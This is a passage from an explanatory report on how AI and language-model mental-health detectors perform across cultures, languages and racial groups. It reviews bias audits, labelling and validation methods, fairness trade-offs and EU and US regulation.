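But the added sentence about identity changed some of the explanations. On the main collection of suicidal posts, Gemini attributed the writer's distress to a marginalized identity in 4.6% of responses and to a majority identity in 0.5%. For immigrants, the figure was 14% on that collection and 34% on a second one about self-harm. In one case, a model attributed the stress of a writer worried about rent to "your immigration status". When the same post began with "I'm White", the model mentioned financial worries.

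Some of these responses might be reasonable in an ordinary conversation, because a person who opens with "I'm an immigrant" may well think it relevant. Here, however, the researchers had added the sentence, so they knew the original writer had not made the connection. Responses that replaced a problem the writer had mentioned with one they had not are harder to excuse.

A prompt written with a clinician largely removed the problem. It included instructions on how to acknowledge what a person had disclosed, check their safety and direct them to support. Averaged across the models, the share of responses that attributed distress to marginalized identities fell from 1.9% to 0.3% on the main collection. The models also mentioned identity less often overall, which could make them less helpful to someone whose distress does come from discrimination. A model could instead ask whether identity matters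 to the problem, as clinicians do in the DSM's Cultural Formulation Interview.

Another language model judged the responses, though one of the researchers checked 50 of its decisions about blame and agreed with 49. All the posts were in English and the identities reflected American society, so the audit provides little evidence about how models treat users elsewhere.

### The same words in English and Chinese

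A model may judge the same content differently when it is written in another language. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B matching material in English and Chinese. Newer models have since replaced both.

First, the models answered questionnaires about stigma, with items such as "I would feel inadequate if I went to a therapist for psychological help". They then looked for stigmatizing remarks in conversations and rated the depression in social media posts as minimal, mild, moderate or severe.

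| Result | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma about seeking help (1 to 5) | 2.33 | 2.86 | 2.20 | 2.41 |
| Stigma on a scale for health professionals (1 to 5) | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.56 |
| Stigmatizing conversations detected | 46.6% | 42.8% | 54.7% | 44.1% |
| Severity rated correctly | 44.6% | 43.3% | 44.7% | 41.7% |
| Posts with severity underestimated in this language only | 11 | 43 | 17 | 46 |

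Overall accuracy on severity hardly differed between the languages, but the kinds of errors did. With Chinese prompts, both models were much more likely to rate a post as less severe than its label, especially when the label was moderate or severe. They tended to overestimate the severity of posts labeled minimal or mild in both languages, though less so in Chinese.

Both models scored higher in Chinese on six of the seven stigma measures. Two of the measures ask what "most people" believe, so higher scores on those could accurately describe Chinese society. The two measures in the table ask about the respondent's own attitudes, so that explanation does not apply to them. But the experiment does not show that stigma caused the lower severity ratings. The models might have learned both from the same Chinese texts, or the two might have unrelated causes.

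Xu and Hu took the posts from English-language collections and translated them by machine, which let them compare identical content. A second translation method gave broadly the same results. But the experiment cannot show how the models would rate posts that Chinese people wrote themselves. If people in China mention depression only when it is fairly severe, as some survey researchers suspect, a model that also rates their words as milder would underestimate their distress even further.

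In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested models on eight collections of posts labelled for depression or suicidal thoughts. The posts were originally written in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o had F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.95. Without any training on the collections, it matched or beat the best published detector on five of the seven that had one. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, scored between 0.21 and 0.51, so a clinic's choice of model could matter more than its patients' language.

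These scores do not show that GPT-4o works equally well in all six languages, because the collections also differ in their labels and topics, and experts labelled only some of them. GPT-4o could score higher on an easy set of Arabic posts than on a hard set of Spanish ones even if it were better at Spanish.

Raihan and colleagues also translated the posts into English and back, and reported that scores fell by an amount that depended on the language, but their tables do not fit this conclusion. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight collections, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by exactly 0.06. Eight separate measurements would almost never agree so closely, so these figures need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

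### Readers from inside and outside a community

In the audits of severity so far, a model's rating counts as wrong if it differs from a single label, even though people can disagree about how distressed a writer is. For *Whose Assessment of Distress*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) recruited 321 Americans to judge 1,198 posts from six Reddit forums, one each for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. These communities have different habits of talking about trouble, though they are not national cultures and everyone wrote in English.

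For each post, about four members of the community and four outsiders rated the writer's distress as none, mild, or moderate or worse. The researchers combined each group's ratings into one judgment. Insiders agreed with their community's judgment 82.3% of the time and outsiders agreed with it 80.5% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.18. This small advantage may not come from belonging to the community, because the researchers told only the insiders which forum a post came from.

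In some communities, the gap was larger among posts chosen at random rather than by searching for signs of distress. Outsiders thought 86.3% of the veterans' posts sought support, while veterans themselves thought 62.7% did. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, but it fits research on self-reliance among veterans.

The table compares outsiders and several models with the communities' own judgments.

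| Who rated the posts | Same as the community | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human outsiders | 63% | 18% | 19% |
| Olmo 3 (open-weight) | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral 3 (open-weight) | 59% | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3 (open-weight) | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 62% | 19% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57% | 10% | 34% |

The open-weight models were right on 31–44% of the posts that the community judged to show mild distress or none, mostly because they rated the distress too high. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also overrated such posts. Claude Opus 4 did not, but it underrated a third of all posts. Human outsiders overrated and underrated distress about equally, so a lack of insider knowledge cannot by itself explain the open-weight models' errors.

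The models may have given too much weight to alarming phrases. Aquilina and colleagues read the explanations that two of them gave and found that the models often matched an emotional phrase to a level of severity without considering the rest of the story. However, such explanations are not reliable evidence of how a model reached its answer. The way the team chose posts also exaggerated the problem, because many contained emotional language. On the random posts, the open-weight models correctly judged 54% of those with no or mild distress.

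Telling a model which community a post came from and asking it to adopt that community's perspective reduced the overestimates but produced more underestimates. On the women's forum, the share of posts rated too low rose from 8% to 17%. Such a prompt could therefore make a model miss people who need help.

These errors are disagreements with ordinary readers, not with clinicians. Nobody interviewed the writers, so a model that rated a post higher than its community did could have been right about the person's condition. All three commercial models in the table also have newer successors, and because the three erred in different directions, their results are a poor guide to how the successors behave.

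### Screening and treatment advice by race

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) used a better standard for judging whether models were right, a structured diagnostic interview that clinicians had given to 555 people. In a separate interview, the participants talked about recent stressful experiences, with no direct questions about symptoms. Five models read transcripts of that separate interview and decided whether each person had a particular disorder.

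For depression, all five models were more accurate for white participants than for others, by between 3 and 8 percentage points. GPT-5 Mini, the newest, was correct for 84% of white participants and 81% of others. Its gap was wider for anxiety disorders, at 69% and 56%, but GPT-4.1 Mini had no gap there. For post-traumatic stress disorder, every model had little or no gap.

The gaps for depression are small enough to be due to chance, since only about 120 participants were not white. Grouping them together could also hide opposite results for, say, Black and Asian participants.

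Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 14.6% of the participants had major depression. Classifying everyone as not having it would have been right 85.4% of the time, almost the same as the best model's 86%. The two groups may also have had different rates of depression, which would affect accuracy even if the models treated both groups alike. A fair comparison needs sensitivity and specificity for each group.

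When GPT-4.1 Mini missed anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, its written explanation often mentioned symptoms but added that the person was coping, working or had support. If the model did discount symptoms for these reasons, it would be most likely to miss people who have learned to present themselves as coping. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether this happened more in some groups than in others.

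Racial bias may affect treatment advice more than diagnosis. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude, 2025) tested the versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini then available, along with NewMes-15, a medical model based on Llama 3, on ten psychiatric cases. One version of each case did not mention race, one implied that the patient was African American, and one said so. The diagnoses hardly changed, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race. TechTarget's examples include leaving out medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and suggesting guardianship.

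The study had 120 responses, one for each combination of case, version and model. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so each prompt would need to be repeated many times to show whether race made the difference. An audit at Mount Sinai in New York used far more responses, about 1.7 million from nine models, though it covered emergency medicine in general. According to *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* in Becker's Hospital Review, the models sometimes changed their advice when only the patient's background changed, and recommended mental health assessments much more often for some groups. Giving the same diagnoses across groups therefore does not guarantee equal care.

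### What chatbot developers have tested

Chatbots also have to notice distress when nobody has asked them to look for it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) describes an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how the model recognizes distress and directs people to help. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the new version's responses met OpenAI's standards, compared with 27% for the previous version. These overall figures do not show whether the model recognizes distress as well in Bengali as in English.

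OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but warned that such rare conversations are hard to measure. False alarms are a serious problem when the rate is so low. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for most of the 0.07%. Cultural differences could add more false alarms if software mistook a locally normal experience, such as hearing a dead relative at night in Puerto Rico, for psychosis.

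Anthropic runs a separate small model on Claude's website that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it flags one, a banner directs the user to help from a network of services in more than 170 countries. But a user in Japan will see the banner only if the model detects distress in the way they express it. Anthropic's post about the model does not report its accuracy in any language.

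The post reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk. In longer conversations, it did so 86% of the time, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Again, the post doesn't break these results down by language or country. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic has also tested a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, on harmful requests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin, and found minimal differences between them. That is encouraging, but refusing a harmful request is easier than recognizing distress in someone who asks for nothing harmful. The test also covered many kinds of harm, so good overall results could hide a weakness in conversations about suicide.

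A cultural gap seems most likely when people express distress indirectly. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and Llama 4 Scout and found them generally reliable when people stated a crisis outright, though some responses about suicide and self-harm were still inappropriate or harmful. The models handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly. Someone who uses a local idiom of distress, or mentions only headaches and exhaustion, gives this kind of sign. OpenAI has since trained ChatGPT to connect earlier signs of distress with later messages, which could help if the model recognizes the earlier signs.

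Partnership on AI (2026), a group that brings companies together with researchers and civil society, found that AI companies have no shared way of identifying suicidal thoughts or deciding what a good response is. Two companies' scores are therefore not comparable, even in English.

Detection errors will matter more as chatbots begin to act on what they detect. In April 2026, news reports collected in the OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) described a planned feature that would tell a trusted contact when a user may be in crisis. An alert could save a life, but a false one could expose a private conversation. The harm would be greatest where mental illness brings shame on a whole family, because the trusted contact may be the relative the user was hiding the problem from.

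## Labelling and validating detectors for different groups

Developers measure a detector's accuracy by comparing its answers with labels. If the labels are wrong more often for one group than for another, the accuracy figures won't show it, because answers that repeat the labels' mistakes are scored as correct. Testing whether a detector works equally well for different groups therefore has to start with finding out where its labels came from.

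### Four sources of labels

Questionnaire scores are easy to collect, and developers typically label everyone with a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more as depressed. A depressed person who plays down every symptom is then labelled healthy, and the detector learns to classify people who write or speak similarly as healthy. Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media*, add that answers depend on memory and on how respondents want to appear. They want researchers to use questionnaires alongside clinicians' assessments, not in place of them.

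Self-declared diagnoses take even less effort to collect, because software can search for them. *SMHD* (2018) is a large collection built from posts by people who said they had a diagnosis. To get such a label, a person must have reached a clinician, received a diagnosis, accepted it and announced it in words that match the search. Lack of money can keep people from reaching a clinician, and shame can keep them from announcing a diagnosis. A man in Dhaka who writes about severe "tension" would not match the search, and could end up in the comparison group as a healthy person. The same could happen to a Chinese patient whose doctor had diagnosed neurasthenia.

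Some developers ask people to read and label each post. For *EmoMent* (2022), a collection of posts from two South Asian countries, the labellers were three Sri Lankans with master's-level experience in clinical psychology who knew the local culture and its online slang. They were told to judge only what a post stated explicitly, which limits guesswork but could miss distress expressed indirectly. Local knowledge may also matter less than expected, since outsiders in the study of six Reddit communities matched a community's judgment almost as often as its own members did. But all readers see only the text, so both locals and outsiders will mislabel a post if its writer hides distress well.

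Readers also disagree with one another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models*, regard disagreement over psychological labels as a sign of real ambiguity rather than noise. Some of it must be noise, since readers get tired and misread things, but a developer who keeps only the majority label can no longer tell which posts were hard to judge.

Language models now do some of this reading. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), a review of the field, describes how researchers use them to label posts, pick out evidence and write artificial examples. Puspo and colleagues hope models could apply the DSM or ICD criteria more consistently than people do. But consistent labels can still be biased. GPT-4o and Qwen3 tended to rate posts as less severe in Chinese than in English, and a detector trained on their labels would probably do the same.

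A clinical interview is usually the best source of labels, because the interviewer can ask what a patient means by "tension" and whether headaches come with sadness. But patients can hide things from interviewers, clinicians may misjudge people from some groups, and the DSM's requirements limit who can receive a diagnosis. A diagnosis from a medical record is weaker evidence than one from a research interview, since it may rest on a 15-minute appointment and exists only for people who sought care.

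The best practical source of labels is a semi-structured interview in the person's own language, conducted by someone who does not know their questionnaire score. Puspo and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed gave no reason for their choice of labelling instrument.

### Who is missing from the training data

*Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies. More than 90% focused on English posts, and 64% used Twitter. About 80% chose their samples by convenience or by searching for keywords such as "depression", which misses people who never mention mental health. Only about a third reported where the users lived, so readers of the other studies cannot tell which populations the detectors might suit.

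Collections from outside social media are a little more varied. Of the 45 that Puspo and colleagues found, 62% were in English and 18% in Chinese. None was in a language with few digital resources, a category that includes many African and Indian languages. Depression appeared in 33 of the collections and schizophrenia in only five. Just over half recorded age and gender, fewer recorded race or ethnicity, and fewer still income. Both teams searched in English, which probably exaggerated the share of English data but can hardly account for all of it.

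The collections that exist in other languages often have weak labels. One set of 944 Thai forum posts was labelled by searching for words such as "depression" and "anxiety". Raihan and colleagues describe a set of 2,200 Thai tweets about suicide that no expert had checked. *CARMA* (2025) collects Arabic Reddit posts labelled by software. Such collections make the training data more diverse, but they do not ensure that a detector learns the right thing about the added groups.

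### Different labels reward different clues

In *The Divergence Hypothesis*, Hassan (2026) used 12,906 English posts from four collections to examine how the source of the labels affects what a detector learns. Human readers had labelled two of the collections by judging whether each post expressed stress or distress. The other two were labelled automatically, based on whether the writer reported a diagnosis or on keywords and the forum where the post appeared.

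Hassan used simple models that relied on writing style, such as the rhythm of sentences, negation and the frequency of broad types of word. Hassan then added short sequences of letters, which mostly capture the specific words a writer uses. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over distressed and other posts.

| Collection | Source of labels | Style only | Style and specific words |
|---|---|---|---|
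| Reddit | Human readers | 0.739 | 0.679 |
| Twitter | Human readers | 0.701 | 0.617 |
| Twitter | Self-reported diagnosis | 0.504 | 0.567 |
| Reddit | Forum and keywords | 0.681 | 0.658 |

On average, adding specific words lowered the score by 0.072 with human labels and raised it by 0.020 with automatic ones. Hassan concludes that recognizing vocabulary improves a detector's score on automatic labels, while human readers respond more to how something is written.

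The table supports this only in part. All the improvement came from the tweets with automatic labels, while on Reddit the specific words lowered the score with both kinds of label. The human-labelled tweets also no longer contained certain stress keywords, which would make vocabulary less useful there regardless of who labelled them. And the two kinds of label describe different things, since a person with a diagnosis is not distressed in every post. Hassan accepts that a proper test would give the same posts both kinds of label.

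The choice of label can also change how well the same software appears to perform. Llama 3, a language model that Hassan gave three examples to learn from, flagged 98% of the distressed posts in the human-labelled Reddit collection but only 20% of the positive posts in the automatically labelled Twitter collection.

Hassan did not compare cultural groups, but a detector could work less well for some of them. If researchers find cases by searching for "I was diagnosed with depression", a detector can score well by learning the vocabulary of people who talk about diagnoses. It will do badly for people who are just as ill but use other words.

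### A perfect score that hides 80 missed cases

Suppose a developer collects data from two groups of 1,000 people, one open about distress and the other reticent. In each group, 200 people have depression. The developer labels everyone with a questionnaire that has 90% specificity in both groups, but 85% sensitivity in the open group and 60% in the reticent one.

| | Open group | Reticent group |
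|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 200 |
| True cases labelled as depressed | 170 | 120 |
| True cases labelled as healthy | 30 | 80 |
| Healthy people labelled as depressed | 80 | 80 |
| Everyone labelled as depressed | 250 | 200 |

Suppose a detector reproduces these labels perfectly. Its measured accuracy would be 100% in both groups, and an audit comparing the groups would find no bias. But the detector would miss 30 depressed people in the open group and 80 in the reticent one.

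Comparing the totals with a survey would not reveal the problem either. In the reticent group, the questionnaire labels 200 people as depressed, which matches the true number because the 80 false alarms offset the 80 missed cases. The open group's total does not match, even though its labels are more accurate.

Worse, a developer who trusted the labels would reject a detector that was right about everyone and choose the one that copied the labels' errors. In the reticent group, the accurate detector would flag only 120 of the 200 people labelled "depressed", so its measured sensitivity would be 60%.

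Real detectors do not copy labels perfectly, which can make them more accurate than the labels. If the questionnaire missed 80 people at random, they would write and speak like the 120 it caught, and a detector trained on enough data could learn to recognize them despite their labels. But errors caused by cultural differences are unlikely to be random. If the missed people are mainly those who talk about headaches and exhaustion, the detector will learn to treat such talk as a sign of health, and more data with the same labels will reinforce the error.

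### How to validate a detector for a new group

To discover errors like these, a developer needs evidence from outside the labels. The checks are best done in this order, because a failure at one stage makes the later results hard to interpret:

1. Ask people in the group how they describe the condition, and decide what the detector is supposed to find.
2. Test whether the questionnaire used for labelling is invariant between this group and the groups it already works for.
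3. Have clinicians interview a sample of the group without knowing their questionnaire scores or the detector's answers.
4. Use the interviews to report the detector's sensitivity, specificity and calibration for each group separately.
5. Keep checking after the detector is in use.

The first step matters because a detector can predict a label well without measuring the disorder. Chen, Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts depression from sleep but may be detecting fatigue. In a fishing village where most people are tired from work, such a model could wrongly flag many people as depressed.

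In *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages*, Kandala, Kandala and colleagues (2025) propose a way to link local expressions to clinical terms. A language model would suggest the links. Native speakers would check the usage, clinicians the medical meaning, and anthropologists or other experts the cultural meaning. If the experts still disagreed after discussion, the system would keep both interpretations.

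One of their examples is a Hindi sentence about feeling *ghabraahat*, a kind of anxious unease. In their proposed entry, they note that people often say this about passing stress, that it may indicate anxiety if it persists, and that it is not enough for a diagnosis. This is more useful than a dictionary that translates the word as "anxiety". However, the team has not shown that such entries would improve a detector. Some of the expressions they describe as absent from Western classifications are also ordinary Hindi ways of saying "I am anxious", which the manuals already cover in other words.

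Invariance tests come before the interviews because they are cheaper and can reveal a badly translated question. They cannot replace the interviews, since they would miss a general reluctance to report symptoms.

Researchers have to interview some of the people whom the questionnaire classed as healthy to find the cases it missed. In the reticent group above, a team might interview all 200 people labelled as depressed and, to save money, a random 200 of the other 800. It would find 120 cases among those labelled as depressed and about 20 among the others. Dividing 120 by 140 would give a sensitivity of 86%, which is too high because the team interviewed only a quarter of those labelled as healthy. The 20 cases found there represent about 80, so the true sensitivity is 120 out of 200, or 60%.

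A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often people have the disorder. Of the people it gives a 30% chance of depression, about 30% should have it. A detector can be well calibrated overall while its probabilities are too high for one group and too low for another, so developers need to check calibration within each group.

Some developers skip even the basic precaution of testing on new people. Eight of the 47 studies that Cao and colleagues reviewed either did not separate their data properly or did not explain how they separated it.

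Once a detector is in use, a clinic usually assesses only the people it flags, so the clinic doesn't learn how many cases it misses. If the detector starts to miss more cases in one group, the clinic's records will just show fewer patients from that group. To notice this, the clinic has to keep interviewing a small random sample of people the detector did not flag. It should also repeat the tests when the software changes, or when people begin to talk about distress differently, as patients in Hunan did within a generation.

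### How many people a test needs

Many studies of detectors are too small to say much about any one group. To estimate sensitivity with 95% confidence, the number of true cases required is about

1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

If sensitivity is around 80% and the acceptable margin is five percentage points either way, estimating it requires 246 cases in each group (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025). To find them, a team would have to interview about 2,460 people per group at a prevalence of 10%, or 4,920 at 5%. Specificity is much easier to estimate because most people are not cases.

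Even with 246 cases per group, a study could easily miss a real five-point difference in sensitivity between two groups, because the margin of error on that difference would be about seven points. The seven-country Twitter test had 15 depressed Nigerian users, so the margin of error around a sensitivity of 80% would be about 20 points.

Teams can do fewer interviews if they select a higher proportion of people who are likely to be cases, such as those who screened positive. The reduction is smaller than it looks, because each missed case found among the remaining people then counts several times, which makes the estimate less precise. Teams could also recruit patients from clinics, but those patients may be more ill, or more used to talking about their illness, than the people the detector is meant to find.

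Few developers could afford 2,460 interviews for each of ten groups. Others could concentrate on the groups that will use the detector most and those for whom it seems most likely to fail. For the remaining groups, running a small study and reporting its wide margin of error is more honest than merging several minorities into one group, where opposite errors can cancel out and go unnoticed.

### Why fairness measures conflict

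A detector might be considered fair if it has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group, or if a positive result is equally likely to be right regardless of group. Both standards seem reasonable, but a detector can rarely meet both when a disorder is more common in one group than in another.

The chance that a positive result is right is

sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

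The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 people. The detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both.

| | 20% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 50 |
| True cases flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Share of the group flagged | 24% | 13.5% |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 67% | 30% |

The detector has the same error rates in both groups, but most of its positive results are correct in the high-prevalence group and wrong in the low-prevalence group. This is because the low-prevalence group has fewer true cases and more healthy people who can be flagged by mistake.

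The developer could raise the cut-off for the low-prevalence group until 67% of its positive results were correct, but the detector would then miss more cases. If the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity in that group would fall from 80% to about 44%. The detector would find 22 of the 50 depressed people instead of 40.

In 2016, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that such conflicts are unavoidable. When prevalence differs between two groups, a useful detector cannot have equal sensitivity, equal specificity and equally reliable positive results in both unless it raises no false alarms. Another standard, flagging the same share of each group, makes little sense when the disorder really is more common in one of them.

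The right measure depends on what happens after a positive result. If a clinician will interview everyone the detector flags, equal sensitivity across groups matters most, because a false alarm takes an hour of the clinician's time, while a missed case may go untreated. If the software alerts a relative automatically, the accuracy of positive results matters more.

All of this assumes that the developer knows the true prevalence. In the earlier example, the open and reticent groups both had a true prevalence of 20%, but the labels put it at 25% in the open group. The two measures would then seem to conflict only because of a labelling error. Researchers still dispute how much of the variation in depression rates between countries is real, so developers should not assume that a gap in labelled prevalence reflects a real difference between groups.

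### Missed cases and false alarms

A missed case can mean months of untreated illness or, at worst, a suicide. The harm is greater if a health service uses the detector to decide who sees a clinician, because a person it misses may have no other chance to be diagnosed. If the detector misses more people in a group that already gets less care, it will widen the gap in care while appearing to treat everyone alike.

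False alarms harm people too, because they can lead to needless treatment, a visit from the police or a record that an employer or insurer later sees. They also use up clinicians' time. In the low-prevalence group above, a clinic would have to assess 95 healthy people to find 40 depressed ones, which a district with one psychiatrist might be unable to do.

The two harms together determine how sure a detector should be before it flags someone. If its probabilities are well calibrated, it should flag a person when the probability of the disorder is above

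harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed case)

If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag anyone whose probability of having the disorder is above 10%. Where a suspected mental illness shames a whole family, a false alarm might do three times as much harm as it does elsewhere. The threshold would then be 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%. So the best threshold can differ between places even if the disorder and the detector's accuracy do not. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but every threshold implies a judgment about how they compare, and the people affected should have a say in that judgment.

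### Should each group have its own cut-off?

A single cut-off treats people equally only if a score means the same thing in every group. Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 4. In a group that discloses symptoms openly, depressed people average 14 and others average 5. Whether a lower cut-off would help a more reticent group depends on whether depressed people, others, or both hold back.

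| Group | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | 84% | 89% |
| Reticent, if everyone scores 3 points lower | 10 | 60% | 98% |
| Reticent, if everyone scores 3 points lower | 7 | 84% | 89% |
| Reticent, if only depressed people score 3 points lower | 10 | 60% | 89% |
| Reticent, if only depressed people score 3 points lower | 7 | 84% | 69% |

If everyone in the reticent group scores lower, a cut-off of 7 removes the problem. Using the same cut-off for every group would look equal but leave 40% of the reticent group's depressed people undetected. If only the depressed people score lower, a cut-off of 7 detects just as many of them but also wrongly flags nearly a third of healthy people.

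A separate cut-off also cannot fix a detector whose scores barely reflect depression in a particular group, which is what Rai and colleagues found for Black Facebook users. A lower cut-off would have flagged more of these users, but it would barely have distinguished those who were depressed from those who were not.

The strongest argument against separate cut-offs is that somebody has to decide which group each person belongs to. A woman born in Toronto to parents from Changsha might get the wrong cut-off whichever group the clinic chose. Software that guessed her ethnicity from her name or voice would add its own errors. Cut-offs based on small local studies are also unreliable, and even accurate cut-offs can go out of date.

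Such adjustments have caused problems in medicine before. American laboratories long used formulas that gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than white patients with the same blood test result, which could delay specialist care and transplants. In 2021 the main American kidney organizations recommended a formula that does not use race.

Separate cut-offs for different language versions of a detector are easier to defend, because the clinic knows which version a person used and translation can change the scores. The same goes for settings such as a family doctor's surgery and a psychiatric ward. Cut-offs based on race or ethnicity need much stronger evidence. It is often better to ask more questions of anyone whose score is near the cut-off, which helps reticent people without first assigning them to a group.

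### What EU and US rules require

The European Union's main law on such software, the AI Act, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. A detector is likely to be high-risk if a company sells it as a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, or if it infers emotions from faces or voices. Software that infers distress only from text and is sold without medical claims may fall outside both categories.

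Developers of high-risk systems must use data that represent the people the system is meant for and reflect the place and setting where it will be used. They must look for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and act to correct them. Where appropriate, their instructions must describe how well the system performs for particular groups. The Act sets no minimum sensitivity for each group and does not specify which of the conflicting measures of fairness to use.

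These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

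The amendments also make it easier to test for bias. European privacy law restricts the use of data about ethnicity and health, so a developer may lack the information needed to compare groups. Under the new Article 4a, developers of high-risk systems may use such data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Other developers, and organizations that use AI systems, may do so under similar conditions, but the article does not require them to. For example, the company behind a text-based wellness app may use such data to check whether the app misses more cases in one ethnic group.

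One condition is that the developer must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the permitted storage period ends. This makes long-term monitoring harder, because the developer would probably have to collect the data again to repeat the check a year later.

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for AI in medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's version when it voted on 3 December 2026. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. Its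 members sell such checks, so they have an interest in the outcome. Parliament was aiming for a full vote in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU (2026). If device law becomes the main framework, the duty to test medical detectors for bias will depend on how much of the AI Act's wording it adopts.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software that companies sell for diagnosing disorders. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that companies report results by characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, but such guidance is not binding.

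Health providers and insurers that receive federal money have a firmer duty. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act prohibited them from discriminating through the tools they use to make decisions about care. From May 2025, it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A detector that analyses only a voice recording may have no such input. If so, a hospital would not have to identify it, even if it missed far more cases in one group than in others. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

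Another federal rule from 2024 made companies that sell certified health-record software disclose how they tested the predictive tools they supplied, including for fairness. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping that requirement.
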